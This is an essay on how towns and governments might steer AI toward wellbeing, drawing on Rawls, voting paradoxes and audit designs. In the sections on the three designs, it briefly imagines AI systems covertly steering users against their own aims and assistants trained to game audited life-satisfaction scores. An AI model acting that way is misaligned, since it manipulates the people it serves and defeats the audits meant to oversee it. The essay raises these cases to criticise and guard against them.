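Companies have tried a simpler version, a public constitution. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about a thousand demographically representative people to draft principles for a language model. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, the model trained on these principles showed less bias on several social dimensions and did equally well on benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its Model Spec where their views differed from its policies. It rejected some proposals,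 including custom political content and erotica, because of the risks. The company may have been right about this, but the public's role was only advisory.

Communities that disagree can each follow their own view only if they don't have to share the result. Two orchestras can use coaches with opposite views on long hours, but a town can't both sell its only concert hall and keep it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want people to negotiate norms for AI instead of pooling their preferences, accept that negotiations can fail. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, they would let each party run its own system. Where it does affect outsiders, failed negotiations could lead to conflict or exploitation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people would at least agree on minimum safety standards.

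They also suggest that designers could follow rules people would agree to if they negotiated. That saves time, but it lets a designer claim the consent of people nobody has asked. Real bargains can also be unfair, since the town's 100 badly-off residents may accept almost any terms if they have nothing to offer or withhold. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss requiring a fair starting position, or terms that nobody could reasonably reject. Some court or assembly would have to decide when the parties had met either standard.

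A community can also use its freedom against its own members. Suppose a majority of Lena's community voted for its add-on to leave evening classes out of its answers to women. Lena, who keeps house for her brothers and uses the add-on, is free to switch, but that freedom helps her little if she has never heard of another version or if her brothers control the account. Similarly, a parent chooses the homeschooling package for a fifteen-year-old.

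Laukkonen and colleagues respond that AI should rest on values that at least "do not preclude" liberty and pluralism. They admit that some cultures reject these values, and that designers then have to take sides. To protect Lena, a common authority would have to require every add-on to tell users about the alternatives, and act against communities that trap their members. Decentralised oversight therefore still needs a central authority, though its job is much smaller than defining the good life.

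Without that protection, a government could present its own control as the community's choice. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast their proposal with China, where the law requires generative AI to align with core socialist values set by the Communist Party. Many communities also have strict values, but a dissenter can leave a small community, such as a choir, more easily than a country.

A few companies might also supply the models that all the add-ons run on, and could change those models or raise their price. Mazzucato and Valletti (2025), in *Governing AI in the Public Interest*, want governments to foster a decentralised innovation system that serves the public good. They were responding to a British government plan to increase publicly controlled computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030. Public computers would give small communities an alternative supplier, as long as ministers couldn't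 decide which communities used them.

### Means for any life

Rawls offers a way to define the common authority's job. In "Social unity and primary goods", an essay in Sen and Williams's collection, he lists what citizens need whatever they want from life: basic liberties, free movement and choice of occupation, access to positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Under his "social division of responsibility", society secures a fair share of these primary goods for everyone, and individuals choose their own ends and adjust them to the share they can expect.

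Rawls imagines a society of two groups. One loves contemplating nature, the other loves risk and competition, and each finds the other's way of life distasteful. He thinks they have no common scale for comparing their lives, but they can still agree that both need liberty and income.

The difference from utilitarianism shows in how each compares people. A utilitarian comparison has the form

w = u(x, y)

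where w is a person's wellbeing, x is her circumstances, and y is everything about her that affects her satisfaction, including her desires and final ends. Rawls replaces this with

g = f(x, p)

where x now lists only her primary goods, and p stands for abilities that he assumes all citizens have to a sufficient degree. Mara's love of the cello belongs in y but not in p. If she and Ivo have the same liberties, income and opportunities, they are equally well placed as far as justice is concerned, even if she rates her life 6 and he rates his 8.

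Rawls accepts that this ignores some differences in satisfaction. One person may be happy with milk, bread and beans while another is distraught without expensive wine. A system that evened out their satisfaction would have to spend more on the wine drinker, which Rawls thinks is unfair to people who have adjusted their tastes to their means. A council therefore doesn't owe Mara a £50,000 cello, however much she wants one. It also can't take away her basic liberties to please her neighbours, and she can't sign those liberties away. Terms of service that gave her a free assistant in return for her vote would be void.

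Equal shares can still leave people with unequal lives, because someone who needs a wheelchair can do less with the same income. Rawls leaves special medical needs aside and suggests that Sen's measure of basic capabilities may be needed alongside his own. He also holds people responsible for their ends only because he assumes they can revise them. Lena has had little chance to do so. The assumption is also doubtful for someone whose AI assistant has shaped her tastes since childhood. If a company's assistant taught Mara to want expensive bows, it seems unfair to hold her alone responsible for wanting them. Institutions that provide the means for any way of life may now also have to protect people from hidden influence on what they want.

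### Choosing a measure democratically

Primary goods leave officials with less to measure, but somebody still has to weigh income against opportunity, and many councils will want to track happiness too. An obvious answer is to let residents vote on the measure. Suppose they split into three equal groups with these rankings, from best to worst:

- life ratings, daily mood, flourishing
- daily mood, flourishing, life ratings
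- flourishing, life ratings, daily mood

Two-thirds prefer life ratings to mood, two-thirds prefer mood to flourishing, and two-thirds prefer flourishing to life ratings. Whichever measure the council adopts, a majority would prefer another. If the council holds a vote between two measures and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so the official who sets the order of the votes decides the result. The council could avoid this by publishing all three measures and explaining its decision whenever they conflict.

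Residents may also pick whatever measure favours them. Google DeepMind (2023) recommends choosing the principles that AI systems follow from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people don't know their own position, much as a friend might cut a birthday cake without knowing which slice she will get. The town's residents can't fully do this, because they already know whether they are badly off. But they could choose the measure and the weights before anyone knows which programmes will be on offer, which would make it harder to tailor the choice to one programme.

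The choice should also be open to revision. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues for "viatopia", a society well placed to reach an excellent future without yet knowing what that future looks like. A town could apply this idea by making its measure lapse after five years unless residents renew it.

A vote that gives the council authority over its budget doesn't give the majority authority over what Mara should live for. ai@cam's *Universities play a vital role in the future of AI* (2025), an opinion piece from Cambridge, says public dialogues have found that people want AI to tackle challenges to shared health and wellbeing, but also to strengthen their personal interactions and support democratic government. These wishes don't obviously call for a single objective.

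### Three ways to combine the aims

The table compares three of the ways the town could combine the two aims. It uses programmes X, Y and Z as examples, which raise total life satisfaction by 130, 100 and 110 points respectively, though X makes the badly off worse off.

| | Population objective limited by rights | Personal assistants limited by harm to others | Population measures used only for audits |
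|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the measure | The council, after a public vote | Each user sets their own goals; lawmakers define harm | An assembly chooses what auditors measure; users set their assistants' goals |
| Who can contest it | Voters can replace it; residents can go to court over their rights | Users can overrule or change their assistant; people it harms can complain | Users keep control of their assistants; anyone can challenge a published audit |
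| Mara | The system can't stop her playing, but it can favour other activities | Her assistant helps her practise but won't sabotage a rival | Her assistant helps her practise; auditors check how its users fare |
| The three programmes | Z on the plain sum if rights exclude X; otherwise X | Residents decide, and X wins if they vote for their own gain | The council decides, and auditors report the effects on each group |

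**A population objective limited by rights.** Whether rights rule out X depends on how it harms the 100 residents. If it evicts them, a right to housing rules it out. If it closes a day centre they have no legal right to, X is still allowed and has the highest total. Even if rights rule out X, the council has to decide how much extra weight, if any, to give the badly off.

The main danger is that a system built to maximise a score will exploit whatever the list of rights leaves out. It can't ban the cello, but it could close the rehearsal room for long repairs and offer Mara free swimming at the same hour. Each step might be legal, and she would struggle to prove that the system was steering her. Officials could also change the measure when the results embarrassed them.

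Carnegie UK's call for governments to make collective wellbeing their main approach to AI comes closest to this design, since it counts a democratic voice as part of wellbeing. The *Public AI White Paper* also gives states a leading role in creating AI for the common good, though not through a single measure. The British government's plan, as Mazzucato and Valletti describe it, instead aims to improve public services and cut costs with AI, which need not raise anyone's life satisfaction. Nor does the public always benefit when AI is meant to serve a public purpose. The AI Accountability Lab's *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* warns that companies could profit from large sets of health data while the public gains nothing or is harmed.

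A personal assistant could help each user live by their own lights, within limits set by harm to others. OpenAI and Anthropic favour something like this in their published rules, which leave users to make decisions about their own lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar ideal, an assistant that would leave hard choices to the user but might talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and might refuse a request to harm others directly.

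This design doesn't determine how a town should spend its money. If assistants explain the programmes accurately and residents vote for their own gain, X wins. No assistant has harmed anyone by telling its user what X would do for her. So the council still needs an aim of its own, or residents have to care about more than their own gain.

The limit also depends on what counts as harm. A narrow definition allows small losses spread over many people, such as those from personalised news. A broad definition might let Ivo silence the cello because it annoys him. If one company supplied assistants to 800 of the 1,000 residents, its definition would work much like a local law nobody had voted for. Lena, who asks only for recipes, might also receive only recipes.

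**Population measures used only for audits.** In this arrangement, auditors compare an assistant's users with similar people who don't use it, but the assistant never tries to raise Mara's life rating. If the users' friendships are getting worse, the company has to find out why and fix the product, but nobody tells Mara to put down her bow. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly suggest that governments define broad flourishing outcomes and license independent bodies to check them. Wachter's subsidy plan also uses a population measure to hold companies to account.

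This seems the best way to learn from population data without using it to direct people's lives, but a measure used for auditing can become an objective. If a company's licence depends on its users' average rating, the company has a reason to train its assistants to raise that rating, and Mara's assistant may start to discourage her from playing the cello. The company could also drop its unhappiest customers. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 users rate their lives 4 and the rest rate theirs 7. Refusing to serve the 1,000 would raise the average from 6.7 to 7 without helping anyone.

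A regulator could discourage the first trick by not rewarding high scores and acting only on evidence of serious harm. Comparing users with similar non-users makes the second trick less useful. Auditors could also test whether assistants follow their users' stated goals, to catch companies that quietly replace those goals with their own.

Audits can miss harm as well. If half the town uses an assistant and ratings vary as much as they do in American surveys, the assistant would have to lower its users' average rating by about a quarter of a point for the difference between users and non-users to be twice its standard error. Smaller harms would show up only in much larger groups. Mara's loss might not show up at all, so she would still need a way to complain about her assistant.

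### One model in two roles

A council might use the same chatbot to ration home care and to help residents appeal against its decisions. If an elderly man asks for help appealing a cut to his care hours, raising total wellbeing may mean giving those hours to someone else, while serving him means trying to win them back. The chatbot would have a conflict of interest that would bar a lawyer from representing both him and the council.

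The council could still use one model for both jobs if it ran two copies with different instructions. One copy would ration care by the council's published measure, and the other would argue the man's appeal within the law. The council shouldn't be able to read what he tells his assistant or change its instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly propose norms for each role an AI system fills, instead of one set of preferences for a single powerful system to satisfy. An independent body would decide the appeal, since a third copy of the model might share the mistakes of the other two.
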